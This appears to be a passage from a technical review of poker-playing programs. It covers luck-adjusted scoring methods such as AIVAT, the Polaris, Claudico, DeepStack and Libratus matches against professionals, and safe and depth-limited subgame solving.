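A program's developers know its whole strategy, and Bowling, Johanson and colleagues used this knowledge in a method called Imaginary Observations. The opponent in the example could not see the program's card, so they would have bet the king in the same way if the program had held the jack. The two cards were equally likely. The program always folds the jack to a bet, and it folds the queen two times in three. The method scores all these possibilities at once:

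1/2 × (−1) + 1/2 × [2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × (−2)] = −7/6

This estimate is unbiased because the opponent's probability of betting is the same in every case and cancels out. That leaves only the program's own probabilities, which the developers know exactly. Over many games, the program would hold these cards and take these actions at the rates the formula uses.

The calculation needs the opponent's cards as well as the program's strategy. If the cards are missing because the opponent folded, the guarantee no longer holds. The method also cannot correct for the opponent's good luck in drawing the king. In hold'em, it does not remove the luck of the public cards or of any random choice that does not end the hand.

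Researchers can combine Imaginary Observations with DIVAT, which corrects for luck in the cards dealt. In Johanson's tests with limit programs, DIVAT alone reduced the standard deviation from 5,100–5,400 mbb/g to about 2,000. Combining Imaginary Observations with a simpler form of DIVAT reduced it to 1,700–1,800.

### AIVAT: correcting the program's own choices

Burch and colleagues' method, AIVAT, averages over the program's possible cards and adds a correction for every random choice the program makes, as well as for every chance event. In the example, averaging over the program's cards and actions gives −7/6 as before. AIVAT then corrects for the opponent's card. An equilibrium program loses an average of 7/6 when the opponent has the king and wins 1/18 overall, so the king cost it 11/9:

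−7/6 + 11/9 = 1/18

The result, 1/18, equals the program's average win per hand against equilibrium play. AIVAT has removed all the luck from the hand, so only a mistake by the opponent could raise the score. If the opponent had bet the queen, which player 1 never does in equilibrium, the same calculation would give 2/9, or 1/6 more.

AIVAT needs at least one player's strategy, the other players' private cards, and an estimate of each situation's value. Wrong estimates don't bias the result, because each correction is the average estimated value before a choice minus the estimated value after it, and these differences average to zero. A player therefore can't improve their adjusted score by playing to suit the method.

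Better estimates remove more noise. In no-limit hold'em, Burch and colleagues took their estimates from a very small abstraction of 8 million information sets and scored a million hands of a program playing itself:

| Method | Standard deviation (mbb/g) |
|---|---|
| Counting chips | 13,000 |
| MIVAT | 10,600 |
| MIVAT with Imaginary Observations | 8,000 |
| AIVAT | 4,000 |

A match scored with AIVAT would need about a tenth as many hands for the same precision. In Leduc hold'em, AIVAT cut the standard deviation by 99.8% when it had nearly exact estimates and knew only one player's strategy. When the opponent called or raised at random, the estimates fit the play less well and the reduction was 75%.

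The freedom to choose any estimates also makes cheating possible. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) took 10,000 public hands from the Pluribus experiment and fitted the estimates to those same hands. With one set of estimates, all 14 players appeared to win more than 2,000 mbb/g, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. With others, they could "prove" either that a given player had won or that the same player had lost. The proof that the method is unbiased assumes that the estimates do not depend on the hands being scored, so researchers must fix the estimates before seeing the data.

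Kim and Sandholm also tried giving less weight to hands whose estimates were uncertain. This reduced the number of hands needed by about 27% compared with counting chips. The 43% reduction they report is relative to an unweighted version of their method, which was noisier than counting chips.

### Polaris against Laak and Eslami, 2007

In July 2007, Alberta's program Polaris played four duplicate matches of heads-up limit hold'em against Phil Laak, a well-known professional, and Ali Eslami, the teammate he chose. The matches took place over two days at the AAAI conference in Vancouver. In each match, one player played 500 hands on a stage and the other played 500 in a hotel room.

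To win a match, a team had to finish more than 25 big blinds (25 mbb/g) ahead across the two rooms. The standard error for a match of this length is about 80 mbb/g, so a match between equally strong teams would still produce a winner about three times in four.

Polaris tied the first match, won the second, and lost the last two. The results page of the University of Alberta's *The First Man-Machine Poker Championship* lists the humans as $395 ahead after 3,990 hands with a big blind of $10, a lead of about 10 mbb/g with a margin of error of roughly 79. The university called the difference in skill statistically insignificant and said that Polaris may have made slightly better decisions. The press also treated the contest as close, as in Boyle's (2007) headline, *Humans Beat Poker Bot ... Barely*.

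The second match shows how much the cards mattered. Laak won 319 mbb/g from Polaris, while Eslami lost 503 playing the same deals from the opposite seat. After Johanson adjusted for luck with Imaginary Observations and DIVAT, Polaris was ahead by 66 mbb/g against Laak and 59 against Eslami.

### Polaris against limit specialists, 2008

For its second match, Alberta recruited heads-up limit specialists through StoxPoker, a poker training website. The team of seven included Matt Hawrilenko, whom other professionals widely considered the world's best at the game. They played two duplicate matches online and four in Las Vegas, again with 500 hands per player and a margin of 25 big blinds.

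The new Polaris had five strategies. One approximated an equilibrium, and the other four were more aggressive in different ways. During play, the program used a technique called Imaginary Observations to estimate how well each strategy would have done against the current opponent, and switched to the most promising one. These estimates were biased because the program did not see the hands its opponent folded.

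Polaris won three matches, lost two and tied one. One loss was by 25.5 big blinds, the smallest possible winning margin, according to the University of Alberta's *The Second Man-Machine Poker Competition*. In total, Polaris won 195 big blinds over 6,000 hands, or 32.5 mbb/g, with a margin of error of about 65. Neither the total nor the result of any single match was statistically significant.

Johanson published a luck-adjusted analysis of both events in 2016. The table gives Polaris's results in mbb/g, with 95% margins calculated from his standard deviations. The margins for the unadjusted scores range from 140 to 181.

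| Match | Outcome for Polaris | Unadjusted score | Luck-adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007, first | Tie | +7 | +47 ± 53 |
| 2007, second | Win | +91 | +62 ± 54 |
| 2007, third | Loss | −82 | +32 ± 58 |
| 2007, fourth | Loss | −57 | +65 ± 49 |
| 2008, first online | Loss | −25.5 | – |
| 2008, second online | Win | +120 | +63 ± 61 |
| 2008, first live | Tie | +5 | −4 ± 59 |
| 2008, second live | Loss | −50 | +32 ± 54 |
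| 2008, third live | Win | +56 | +88 ± 68 |
| 2008, fourth live | Win | +89.5 | +127 ± 62 |

After the adjustment, Polaris was ahead in all four matches of 2007, and Johanson counts three of those leads as significant. In 2008 it was ahead in four of the five matches he could analyze, three of them significantly. He could not apply Imaginary Observations to the first online match because a technical error had erased the record of which strategy Polaris used in each hand.

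Johanson used a one-sided test, which requires a lead of only 1.64 standard errors. The first match of 2007 passes this test, but its margin in the table would fail a two-sided one. The combined results are clearer. Polaris led by about 52 ± 27 mbb/g in 2007 and 61 ± 27 mbb/g over the five matches in 2008.

### Whether 2008 was the first victory

Researchers usually date the first computer victory over professionals in a meaningful poker match to 2008. The computer did win under the agreed rules, but the match had too few hands for those rules to separate skill from luck. With different cards, the official results of the 2007 and 2008 matches could easily have been reversed.

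The luck-adjusted scores suggest that Polaris was already better than Laak and Eslami in 2007. They show no clear improvement in 2008, since the difference between 52 and 61 mbb/g is well within the margin of error. The program may still have improved a lot, because its 2008 opponents were specialists. Beating them is better evidence of professional strength than beating Laak and Eslami, so 2008 remains a reasonable date for the first victory over leading limit players, but not for when programs first became competitive with professionals in general.

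The reanalysis has some weaknesses as evidence, since Johanson had helped build Polaris and the analysis appeared eight years after the second event. However, the Alberta group had published the theory behind DIVAT before either match, and Imaginary Observations uses no value estimates that anyone could adjust to the data. Kim and Sandholm's warning therefore seems to matter less here than it would for a method fitted after the matches.

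The results also do not show that Polaris was better than every member of the human team. Hawrilenko won 399 mbb/g in his online match and lost 121 in his live one, but over 500 hands a single player's score has a margin of error of more than 400. After adjustment, Polaris was ahead of him by 77 mbb/g in the live match, with a margin of error of about 90.

### Claudico, 2015

Seven years later, Carnegie Mellon University organized the first such match at no-limit. Its program, Claudico, was a successor to Tartanian7, which won the 2014 competition. Claudico followed a precomputed strategy until the river, then calculated a new one for the rest of the hand.

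From April 24 to May 8, 2015, Claudico played 80,000 hands at a casino in Pittsburgh against Doug Polk, Dong Kim, Bjorn Li and Jason Les. The match used duplicate play, with blinds of 50 and 100 chips and stacks of 20,000. Spice and Watts (2015), in *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest*, give each player's final score, which converts to mbb/g as follows:

| Player | Chips won from Claudico | Winnings (mbb/g) |
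|---|---|---|
| Bjorn Li | 529,033 | 265 |
| Doug Polk | 213,671 | 107 |
| Dong Kim | 70,491 | 35 |
| Jason Les | −80,482 | −40 |
| Team | 732,713 | 92 |

Ganzfried, one of Claudico's developers, reports that the human team's lead was significant at the 90% level but not at 95%. If he used a two-sided test, the 95% margin of error was between about 92 and 109 mbb/g. Each player's score had a margin at least twice as wide, so the ranking of the four players is weak evidence of who played best.

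### The dispute over a "statistical tie"

Carnegie Mellon announced the result as a statistical tie. Tuomas Sandholm, who led the project, called that "a tremendous achievement" against players of this level. Polk disagreed, writing, "I'd say the humans have the edge" (Crowe, 2015, *Humans Cruise to $732,713 Win Over Poker AI*). He also told the Los Angeles Times that he doubted the researchers would have called it a tie if Claudico had been ahead (*Artificial intelligence bot vs. the poker pros*, 2015).

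Sandholm pointed out that the lead was less than half a percent of the 170 million chips that the players and Claudico had bet. This comparison does not measure how close the match was, because almost any match between professionals would look like a tie by that standard. The bets averaged about 2,125 chips per hand, so a professional who wins 50 mbb/g, or five chips per hand, wins only about a quarter of a percent of the amount bet.

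The argument from significance is stronger, but failing a 95% test means only that luck remains a plausible explanation for the lead. It doesn't show that the two sides were equally good, and the best single estimate is still that Claudico lost 92 mbb/g, nearly twice what a professional aims to win. Ganzfried himself called it "a relatively decisive win for the humans". For comparison, he notes that Kim had beaten another professional by 139 mbb/g over 15,000 hands, and Polk had beaten one by 247 over the same number.

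AIVAT did not appear until 2016. With the standard deviation from Burch and colleagues' experiments, its standard error over 80,000 hands would have been about 14 mbb/g, small enough to distinguish a difference of this size from luck. The error might have been larger in the actual match, where the stacks were twice as deep.

### Weaknesses the players found

Claudico's most serious problem, in Polk's view, was losing track of the pot after translating a bet outside its abstraction. Ganzfried describes two hands where this went wrong:

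- Claudico held an ace and a four of the same suit and had put in almost 10,000 of its 20,000 chips before the flop, but its strategy assumed about 7,000. It folded to a raise. A call needed to win about 25% of the time to be profitable, and against the opponent's pair of nines it would have won 33%.
- On the flop of another hand, a player raised by slightly less than the smallest amount in the abstraction. Claudico had about a 3% chance of treating this as a call, and it did so. On the turn, it had a pair of kings or tens and a chance at a flush, and had put in about three quarters of its chips. It still folded to an all-in bet.

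Ganzfried and Polk went over both hands after the match and agreed that Claudico's play would have been reasonable if the pot had been the size it assumed. A few more bet sizes would have reduced the errors but left gaps between the sizes. Claudico's river calculation used the correct pot, and Polk considered its river play the strongest part of the program. But mistakes on earlier rounds could end the hand before the river.

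Claudico also chose poor hands for its largest bluffs. In one hand, it bet about 19,000 chips into a pot of 1,700 with three spades on the table and no spade of its own. Holding a spade makes it less likely that the opponent has a flush, so a worthless hand with a spade would have been a better bluff. Claudico's river calculation grouped hands by their chance of winning, so it treated the worst hands the same whether or not they contained a spade.

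The developers noticed the problem too and removed the largest bets from the river calculation partway through the match. Kim later told Ganzfried that the players' analysis showed Claudico had been making money from those bets. The players also concluded that Claudico had profited from limping before the flop, which many poker books call a beginner's mistake. It limped with almost 10% of its hands.

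Les thought the program might need only another year to become clearly better than professionals. Bowling predicted one to three years. DeepStack and Libratus played their matches within two years.

### What a match can measure

The choice of opponents determines what a win means. Heads-up players have no official rating, so rankings are partly subjective, though Ganzfried notes some objective signs, such as who wins long matches and who refuses to play whom. Before the Claudico match, Polk ranked himself first, Kim second and Li third. The difference between the two teams Polaris faced shows that strong general players can be a weaker test than specialists.

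Professionals also need a reason to play their best when the chips have no cash value. The Claudico match had a prize fund of $100,000. The player with the lowest score received $10,000, and each of the others received:

$10,000 + $60,000 × (the player's lead over the lowest score / the sum of the three leads)

By this formula, Li earned about $44,700. Each of the top three could earn more by winning more chips, so they had a reason to keep trying. But the payments depended only on the differences between teammates, so they would have been the same if each player had lost another 200,000 chips to Claudico. The formula also gave the players a financial reason to keep useful discoveries from each other, although they analyzed the program together.

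The players worked from 11 a.m. to 10 p.m., according to the Los Angeles Times, and often spent several more hours studying the day's hands. They had also been able to watch Tartanian7 play before the match. Claudico did not track its opponents' habits, so they could keep using anything they learned about a fixed part of its strategy. Time for study makes a match a harder test of a program because people can find weaknesses that would not show in a short session. Long days help the program because people get tired.

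The program can also change during a match. In 2007 Polaris used a slightly different strategy in each match. The Alberta team agreed to name each strategy and tell Laak and Eslami which one they were facing, so that the players could recognize it if it was used again. In 2015 Carnegie Mellon's supercomputer kept improving Claudico's strategy throughout the two weeks. Crowe reports that Polk was ahead by 400,368 chips after the first week and lost nearly half that lead after the program changed its approach.

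Such changes are fair if both sides accept them, since the humans adapt too. But the final score is an average over several versions of the program and opponents who were learning as they played. Adjusting for luck makes that average more precise, but it doesn't show how strong the last version was.

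## DeepStack and Libratus: solving during play

Claudico calculated a new strategy only on the river, too late to correct its earlier errors about the pot. DeepStack and Libratus started solving much earlier. A program that solves during play can use the actual pot, the actual bet and every distinction between hands, because it only has to solve the part of the game it has reached. But that part can't be solved correctly in isolation.

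### Why part of a poker game cannot be solved alone

A subgame of poker contains everything that can still happen after a given sequence of bets and public cards, for every combination of private cards the players might hold. In *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown and Sandholm (2017) use an invented game, Coin Toss, to show that the right play in a subgame depends on what the opponent could have won elsewhere in the game.

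Player 1 sees how a fair coin lands, and player 2 does not. Player 1 can sell the coin, gaining $0.50 if it landed heads and losing $0.50 if it landed tails. Otherwise, player 1 plays, and player 2 must guess how the coin landed. Player 1 loses $1 if the guess is right and wins $1 if it is wrong.

| Player 2's guess | Player 1's best result with heads | Player 1's best result with tails | Average |
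|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads | +0.50 (sell) | +1.00 (play) | +0.75 |
| Always tails | +1.00 (play) | −0.50 (sell) | +0.25 |
| Heads half the time | +0.50 (sell) | 0 (play) | +0.25 |
| Heads a quarter of the time | +0.50 (either) | −0.50 (either) | 0 |

The last row is player 2's best strategy, since player 1 can always average zero by selling. If the two sale prices were swapped, player 2 should guess heads three quarters of the time. The guessing subgame would keep the same rules and payoffs, so nobody could find player 2's best strategy by studying the subgame alone.

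### Unsafe and safe solving

Researchers use the term "blueprint" for the strategy a program starts with. Suppose that in the blueprint, player 2 guesses heads half the time, guesses tails a quarter of the time, and otherwise forfeits, which pays player 1 $1. Player 1 can win an average of $0.50 against this strategy. Suppose also that in the blueprint, player 1 plays three quarters of the time when the coin lands heads and half the time when it lands tails, so the coin is heads 60% of the time when player 2 has to act.

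The simplest way to improve the blueprint is to treat that 60% as fixed and find the best reply, which is always to guess heads. Player 1 can then sell whenever the coin lands heads and play whenever it lands tails, for an average of $0.75. Solving the subgame this way removes the pointless forfeits but makes player 2 easier to exploit. Researchers call this method unsafe subgame solving.

Neil Burch, Michael Johanson and Michael Bowling published a safe alternative in 2014, called re-solving. It adds a decision at the start of the subgame. For each hand the opponent might hold, the opponent can either enter the subgame or take a payoff equal to the most that hand could have won there against the blueprint. In Coin Toss, these payoffs are 0 for heads and $0.50 for tails. Player 2 then looks for a strategy that gives player 1 no reason to enter with either one. The condition is:

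opponent's best result with hand h against the new strategy ≤ opponent's best result with hand h against the blueprint, for every hand h

If this holds, exploitability cannot exceed the blueprint's. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) still defines safe solving by this guarantee. The argument applies to two-player zero-sum games, and *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (2026) addresses games with more players.

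Safety does not guarantee improvement, because the blueprint itself always meets the safety condition. In Coin Toss, player 2 could safely keep forfeiting a quarter of the time, or stop forfeiting and guess heads anywhere between 50% and 75% of the time. A 2016 refinement called maxmargin picks the strategy that makes the smallest drop in the opponent's results, across all hands, as large as possible. In Coin Toss, it guesses heads 5/8 of the time, which lowers player 1's best average from $0.50 to $0.375, still well above zero.

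Brown and Sandholm got closer to the optimum by changing the payoffs that the opponent can take. They replaced what each hand could win against the blueprint with an estimate of what it would win if both sides played well. In Coin Toss, the correct values are +$0.50 for heads and −$0.50 for tails, and player 2 can hold player 1 to both only by guessing heads a quarter of the time. The method is not strictly safe, because wrong estimates can make the result worse than the blueprint. But if no estimate is off by more than Δ, maxmargin solving produces a strategy at most 2Δ more exploitable than the best one that changes only the subgames.

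This works because a poor strategy can still give good estimates. In a version of no-limit hold'em that ends after the flop, Brown and Sandholm solved an abstraction 0.02% of the size of the full game. A perfect opponent could beat the resulting strategy for player 1 by 112 mbb/g. Yet the abstraction's estimate of player 2's advantage in the game was 35 mbb/g, close to the true 37.

They also accounted for mistakes the opponent must have made to reach the subgame. A player with a seven and a two of different suits should fold before the flop, so a program on the turn can let that hand do slightly better in order to defend better against more likely hands. The allowance cannot exceed what the opponent's mistake cost. If one mistake can lead to several subgames, the program has to divide the allowance among them, or their combined gains could make the mistake profitable.

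Brown and Sandholm tested these methods in shortened games, where they could calculate exploitability exactly. The blueprints grouped hands into buckets in the last betting round, and the program solved that round again without grouping. The figures are in mbb/g:

| Method | Flop game, 2,000 buckets | Flop game, 30,000 buckets | Turn game, 20,000 buckets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | 165.2 | 41.4 | 345.5 |
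| Unsafe solving | 38.2 | 396.8 | 79.3 |
| Re-solving | 101.7 | 23.1 | 251.8 |
| Maxmargin | 77.9 | 19.5 | 234.4 |
| Estimated values, with allowance for mistakes | 38.5 | 9.8 | 72.6 |

Unsafe solving did about as well as the best method in two of these games, but in the third it made the strategy almost ten times more exploitable. It is risky because nobody can tell in advance which result it will produce.

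The same approach can handle bets that the blueprint leaves out. The program adds the opponent's exact bet, solves the subgame that follows, and repeats this after later unexpected bets. Brown and Sandholm called this nested solving. In a test where the blueprint lacked a bet of three quarters of the pot, randomized translation to the nearest sizes had an exploitability of 1,465 mbb/g, and nested solving reduced it to 119 mbb/g.

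### DeepStack: re-solving at every decision

DeepStack, built by researchers in Alberta and Prague, stores no strategy for the whole game. Each time it has to act, it solves the current situation, picks an action, and discards the solution. Moravčík and colleagues call this continual re-solving. This requires DeepStack to carry two lists of numbers from one decision to the next. The first is its own range, the probability that it would have reached this point with each possible hand. The second contains the value that its earlier play allows the opponent to get with each possible hand, which serves as the opponent's payoff for not entering the subgame.

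The lists change as follows:

- When DeepStack acts, it updates its range with Bayes' rule. If it bets three quarters of its strong hands and a quarter of its weak ones, for example, a bet triples the odds that it is strong. It also replaces the opponent's values with those it has just calculated for the chosen action.
- When a public card appears, DeepStack removes hands that contain the card from its range and takes the opponent's values for that card from its last solution.
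- When the opponent acts, neither list changes.

Under the last rule, DeepStack does not have to interpret the opponent's bet, so it cannot make errors like Claudico's. The values already limit what each hand can win, whatever size the opponent bets, and the next calculation starts from the real pot.

Solving to the end of the hand would still take far too long on the first two rounds, so DeepStack looks ahead only to the end of the current round and uses neural networks to estimate what happens after that. On the turn and river it solves to the end of the hand, though on the turn it groups similar hands for the river betting. It also considers only folding, calling, two or three bet sizes and going all-in. These limits leave about 10^7 decision points, which one ordinary graphics card can solve in less than five seconds.

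DeepStack's networks take both players' ranges, the pot and the public cards as input and return a value for every hand each player could hold, whereas a chess program's evaluation function returns one number for a position. CFR changes the ranges in every iteration, so DeepStack has to run the network again each time. The main networks have seven layers of 500 units each and receive the ranges as probabilities over 1,000 groups of similar hands. A final step adjusts the values so that the two players' averages sum to zero. If the averages are +0.10 and −0.06 pots, the step subtracts 0.02, half of their sum, from each to get +0.08 and −0.08.

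### Training the networks

The researchers trained the networks on random situations they had solved, using no hands played by people. CFR passes through many strange strategies before reaching a solution, so the training data had to include ranges that no sensible player would have. To generate these ranges, the researchers sorted the possible hands by strength, split them into a stronger and a weaker half, and divided the probability between the halves at random. They repeated this within each half until they reached single hands.

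DeepStack's turn network was trained on 10 million situations, each solved with 1,000 iterations of CFR+, allowing only folds, calls, pot-sized bets and all-in bets. Solving them took over 175 core-years. The flop network was trained on one million situations, which DeepStack's own solver worked through using the turn network to estimate values once play reached the turn. This took half a GPU-year of computing, spread over 20 graphics cards. A third network, for use before the flop, learned the average of the flop network's values over all 22,100 flops.

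The flop network was trained on less data than the turn network and generalized less well. Its average error score was 0.008 on situations from its training set and 0.034 on new ones, compared with 0.016 and 0.026 for the turn network.

Moravčík and colleagues proved that if the networks' values are off by less than ε and each solution uses T iterations, then:

exploitability < k₁ε + k₂/√T

Here k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. The proof covers an idealized DeepStack that considers every legal bet, so the program that played the match did not have this guarantee. When it acted first in a round, the program also mostly assumed that the opponent's hand came from an estimated range. This sped up the calculation but is unsafe if the estimate is wrong.

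### DeepStack's match with 33 professionals

The International Federation of Poker helped recruit 33 players from 17 countries, who played DeepStack online between November 7 and December 12, 2016. The researchers asked each to play 3,000 hands within four weeks. Eleven finished, one of them late, and the 33 players played 44,852 hands in total. DeepStack won 492 ± 220 mbb/g in chips. Adjusting for luck with AIVAT, which used DeepStack's own value estimates, gave a win rate of 486 ± 40 mbb/g (both ranges are 95% confidence intervals).

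The adjustment made little difference to the total and a great deal to individual results:

| Player | Hands | DeepStack's luck-adjusted winnings (mbb/g) | Unadjusted winnings (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin Sturc | 3,000 | 70 ± 119 | −515 ± 575 |
| Stanislav Voloshin | 3,000 | 126 ± 103 | −65 ± 648 |
| Phil Laak | 3,000 | 212 ± 143 | 774 ± 677 |
| Muskan Sethi | 3,000 | 1,009 ± 184 | 2,144 ± 1,019 |
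| All 33 players | 44,852 | 486 ± 40 | 492 ± 220 |

Sturc finished well ahead in chips, but the adjusted score suggests that he was lucky and that DeepStack played slightly better. He was the only one of the eleven finishers DeepStack did not beat by a statistically significant margin.

The headline figure overstates DeepStack's advantage over players who were trying to win. DeepStack beat the eleven players who finished by an average of 394 mbb/g, which implies a margin of about 740 mbb/g over the 22 who stopped early. Only the three best finishers won prizes ($5,000, $2,500 and $1,250 Canadian), so a player who was far behind had little reason to continue or concentrate. Players could also have up to four games open at once.

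A more common objection concerns the opponents, who had described themselves as professionals when they registered and were not required to have experience with two-player games. In their 2018 paper on Libratus, *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Brown and Sandholm call them professionals who were not specialists in heads-up no-limit. Their loss of 486 mbb/g was nearly two thirds of what a player loses by folding every hand. This margin shows that DeepStack was much better than these opponents, but it also suggests that many of them were weak at this form of the game.

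The local best response test does not depend on the human opponents. Moravčík and colleagues tried four sets of betting options, and local best response lost to DeepStack by between 383 ± 219 and 775 ± 255 mbb/g. It lost by 602 ± 214 mbb/g with the set that concentrated on the flop, where DeepStack relies most on its networks. Against the older programs, the same method had won more than 3,000 mbb/g. DeepStack had removed the weaknesses that this test can find, although its true exploitability remained unknown.

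### Libratus: a blueprint, nested solving and nightly additions

Libratus, by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm at Carnegie Mellon, used a stored strategy, called the blueprint, for the early rounds. They computed the blueprint from an abstraction with about 10^12 decision points. Before and on the flop, the abstraction treated every hand separately and included many bet sizes. It grouped the 55 million possible hands on the turn into 2.5 million buckets and the 2.4 billion on the river into 1.25 million. Brown and Sandholm solved the abstraction with Monte Carlo CFR, modified to skip most actions that had done very badly, which made the algorithm about three times faster.

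On the turn and river, where the buckets were coarse, Libratus used the blueprint only to estimate how much each opposing hand should win, not to choose its own actions. At the start of the turn, it solved the rest of the game without grouping any hands, and it solved again after every bet the opponent made. It did the same earlier in the hand if no further bets were possible. The first time it solved a subgame in a hand, it also raised or lowered all its bet sizes for the rest of that hand by a random amount of up to 8%, so that opponents faced different sizes from hand to hand.

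Before the turn, Libratus still rounded unfamiliar bets to the nearest stored size. Its third component reduced this error during the match. After each day's play, it chose three pre-flop bet sizes based on how often the four opponents had used them and how far each was from the nearest size in the blueprint. It computed responses to them overnight on a supercomputer and added those that were accurate enough by morning to the strategy.

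Libratus used its opponents' bets to find gaps in its own strategy, and it filled most of them with strategies intended to work against anyone. This differed from modeling the opponents and attacking their mistakes, which can open a program to a counterattack. In a riskier version, Libratus calculated its response as if the opponent always used the new bet size, but it used that response only if the opponent chose that size most of the time.

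### The match of January 2017

From January 11 to 30, 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands in Pittsburgh against Jason Les and Dong Kim, who had both faced Claudico, and two other heads-up specialists, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou. It won 147 mbb/g, or about 1.76 million chips in total with a big blind of 100. The later paper on Modicum gives the 95% margin as ±77 mbb/g. Brown and Sandholm report a p-value of 0.0002, meaning that luck alone would produce a result this lopsided about once in 5,000 matches between equal sides. That calculation treats the hands as independent, which is only roughly true because Libratus and the players both changed their play during the match.

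Libratus finished ahead of each player, but its lead over Kim could easily have been luck. Brown and colleagues later gave that margin as 29 mbb/g, with a standard deviation of about 78. The players shared $200,000, with at least $20,000 for each, under a formula like the one in the Claudico match.

Matches against Baby Tartanian8, the 2016 competition winner, show where the strength came from:

| Version of Libratus | Result against Baby Tartanian8 (mbb/g, 95% interval) |
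|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | −8 ± 15 |
| Blueprint without its rarest actions on the turn and river | +18 ± 21 |
| Nested solving, only with bet sizes Baby Tartanian8 knew | +59 ± 28 |
| Full nested solving | +63 ± 28 |

The blueprint alone was no better than the program it was meant to replace. Solving during play added about 70 mbb/g, and almost all of that gain remained when Libratus used only bet sizes familiar to its opponent. The gain therefore came mainly from better play rather than from the opponent's errors in rounding unfamiliar bets.

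Published figures for Libratus's computing vary with what they include. In their short 2017 paper *Libratus*, Brown and Sandholm put the total at about 25 million core-hours. Of these, 13 million went to experiments and evaluation, 6 million to the blueprint, and about 3 million each to nested solving and the nightly additions. During the match, each game had 50 supercomputer nodes available for solving.

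### How the two systems differ

| | DeepStack | Libratus |
|---|---|---|
| Before the turn | Solves at every decision | Mostly follows a stored strategy |
| Turn and river | Solves at every decision | Solves at the start of the turn and after each opposing bet |
| How far it looks ahead | To the end of the round before the turn, then to the end of the hand | Always to the end of the hand |
| Unfamiliar bets before the turn | Answers the exact size | Usually rounds, with new sizes added overnight |
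| Allowance for the opponent's earlier mistakes | No | Yes |
| Hardware during play | One graphics card | 50 supercomputer nodes |
| Main evidence against people | 486 ± 40 mbb/g against 33 professionals | 147 ± 77 mbb/g against four specialists |
| Main evidence against programs | No loss to local best response | Win over Baby Tartanian8 |

DeepStack was more general in design because it needed no blueprint and could respond to any bet in any round. Libratus used a very detailed stored strategy and much more computing in place of DeepStack's network estimates. Neither program used safe solving throughout. Libratus used the unsafe method once in each hand, when play first reached the turn, because that method tended to work well there and required less preparation.

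### Which program was first

The two groups disagree about the origin of the method and about the result. Moravčík and colleagues describe nested solving as similar to continual re-solving but independently developed. Brown and Sandholm say in a footnote to their paper on safe solving that DeepStack used a similar technique "following our study". They had posted a version of that study online in 2016. In their later paper on Libratus, they say that the two groups worked independently and concurrently. Both groups built on re-solving and maxmargin, which members of the DeepStack team had helped invent.

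DeepStack's match ended a month before Libratus's began, and it was the first in which a program beat professionals at heads-up no-limit by a statistically significant margin. Brown and Sandholm call Libratus the first program to defeat top professionals. Both claims can be true, since only the second is about top professionals. Libratus's opponents were among the best in the world at heads-up no-limit and had 20 days to look for weaknesses, while most of DeepStack's opponents played for no more than a few hours in total. The Libratus match is therefore much stronger evidence that programs had passed the best human players.

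DeepStack's larger margin does not mean it was stronger than Libratus, because their opponents were so different. The two programs never played each other, and the DeepStack team did not report a win over an earlier leading program. Brown, Sandholm and Amos (2018), in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, take the lack of such a win as a sign that DeepStack's approach may not be efficient enough for poker. There is some reason to doubt that conclusion, because a program can be hard to exploit without winning much from other programs, and Baby Tartanian8's closest rivals did very badly against local best response.

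### Modicum: depth-limited solving on an ordinary computer

Brown, Sandholm and Amos wanted to look ahead a limited distance without DeepStack's computationally demanding networks. Their solution addresses a problem shown by the modified rock-paper-scissors described earlier, where a one-move search fails because every move has an equilibrium value of zero. The search assumes that the opponent will keep playing the equilibrium strategy whatever player 1 does.

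They instead let the opponent choose among several strategies for the rest of the game at the depth limit. If the opponent can choose rock, paper or scissors there, always playing rock scores −1 because the opponent picks paper, and the search finds the 40-40-20 mix. The opponent has to make the same choice in all states they can't tell apart, so the choice can't depend on player 1's hidden move. With enough strategies to choose from, the solution is provably part of an equilibrium of the full game.

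In practice, a few opponent strategies were enough. At the end of the pre-flop round, the researchers' program, Modicum, let the opponent choose from ten. The first was the blueprint, and the researchers found each of the others by computing a good reply to the program's previous solution. At the end of the flop, the opponent had four choices: the blueprint and three versions of it that folded, called or raised more often. From the turn on, Modicum solved to the end of the hand.

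Its blueprint took 700 core-hours to compute, compared with about 250,000 for Slumbot and 2 million for Baby Tartanian8. It ran on a four-core processor with 16 gigabytes of memory and needed about 20 seconds per hand. The results are in mbb/g with 95% intervals:

| Version of Modicum | Against Baby Tartanian8 | Against Slumbot |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | −57 ± 13 | −11 ± 8 |
| One fixed value at the depth limit | −10 ± 8 | −1 ± 15 |
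| Several strategies at the depth limit | +6 ± 5 | +11 ± 9 |

Modicum's wins were narrow, and Brown and colleagues thought it was probably weaker than Libratus. But it used less than 0.1% of Libratus's computing and memory. Solving during play let hardware comparable to a laptop do much of the work for which Libratus had needed a supercomputer.

### ReBeL: learning the values through self-play

ReBeL, developed at Facebook AI Research in 2020, went back to DeepStack's idea of estimating values from both players' ranges. Its main change was to get training situations from self-play instead of from ranges generated by its developers, as DeepStack had. ReBeL solved the situations that came up as it played against itself and trained its network on the results. In a shortened game, a network trained on random ranges learned nothing useful, while the self-play version was about as exploitable as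 a strategy computed with 125 iterations of CFR on that whole game.

Brown and colleagues also found a way to search safely without adding payoffs for the opponent to take. Suppose player 1 has made a hidden move in the modified rock-paper-scissors, and player 2 calculates the probabilities as 40.01% rock, 39.99% paper and 20% scissors. The best reply to that mix is always paper, which loses two points to scissors. ReBeL stops its calculation at a random iteration and assumes that the opponent follows the strategy from that iteration. The assumed mix varies, so the replies do too, and on average they approach an equilibrium. An opponent who knows the algorithm but not the chosen iteration cannot exploit the replies.

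The next table gives the four programs' results in mbb/g, with all intervals converted to 95%. The last column shows how much local best response lost when it could only call before the turn.

| Program | Against Slumbot | Against Baby Tartanian8 | Against people | Loss by local best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack | – | – | 486 ± 40 | 383 ± 219 |
| Libratus | – | 63 ± 28 | 147 ± 77 | – |
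| Modicum | 11 ± 9 | 6 ± 5 | – | – |
| ReBeL | 45 ± 10 | 9 ± 8 | 165 ± 135 | 881 ± 184 |

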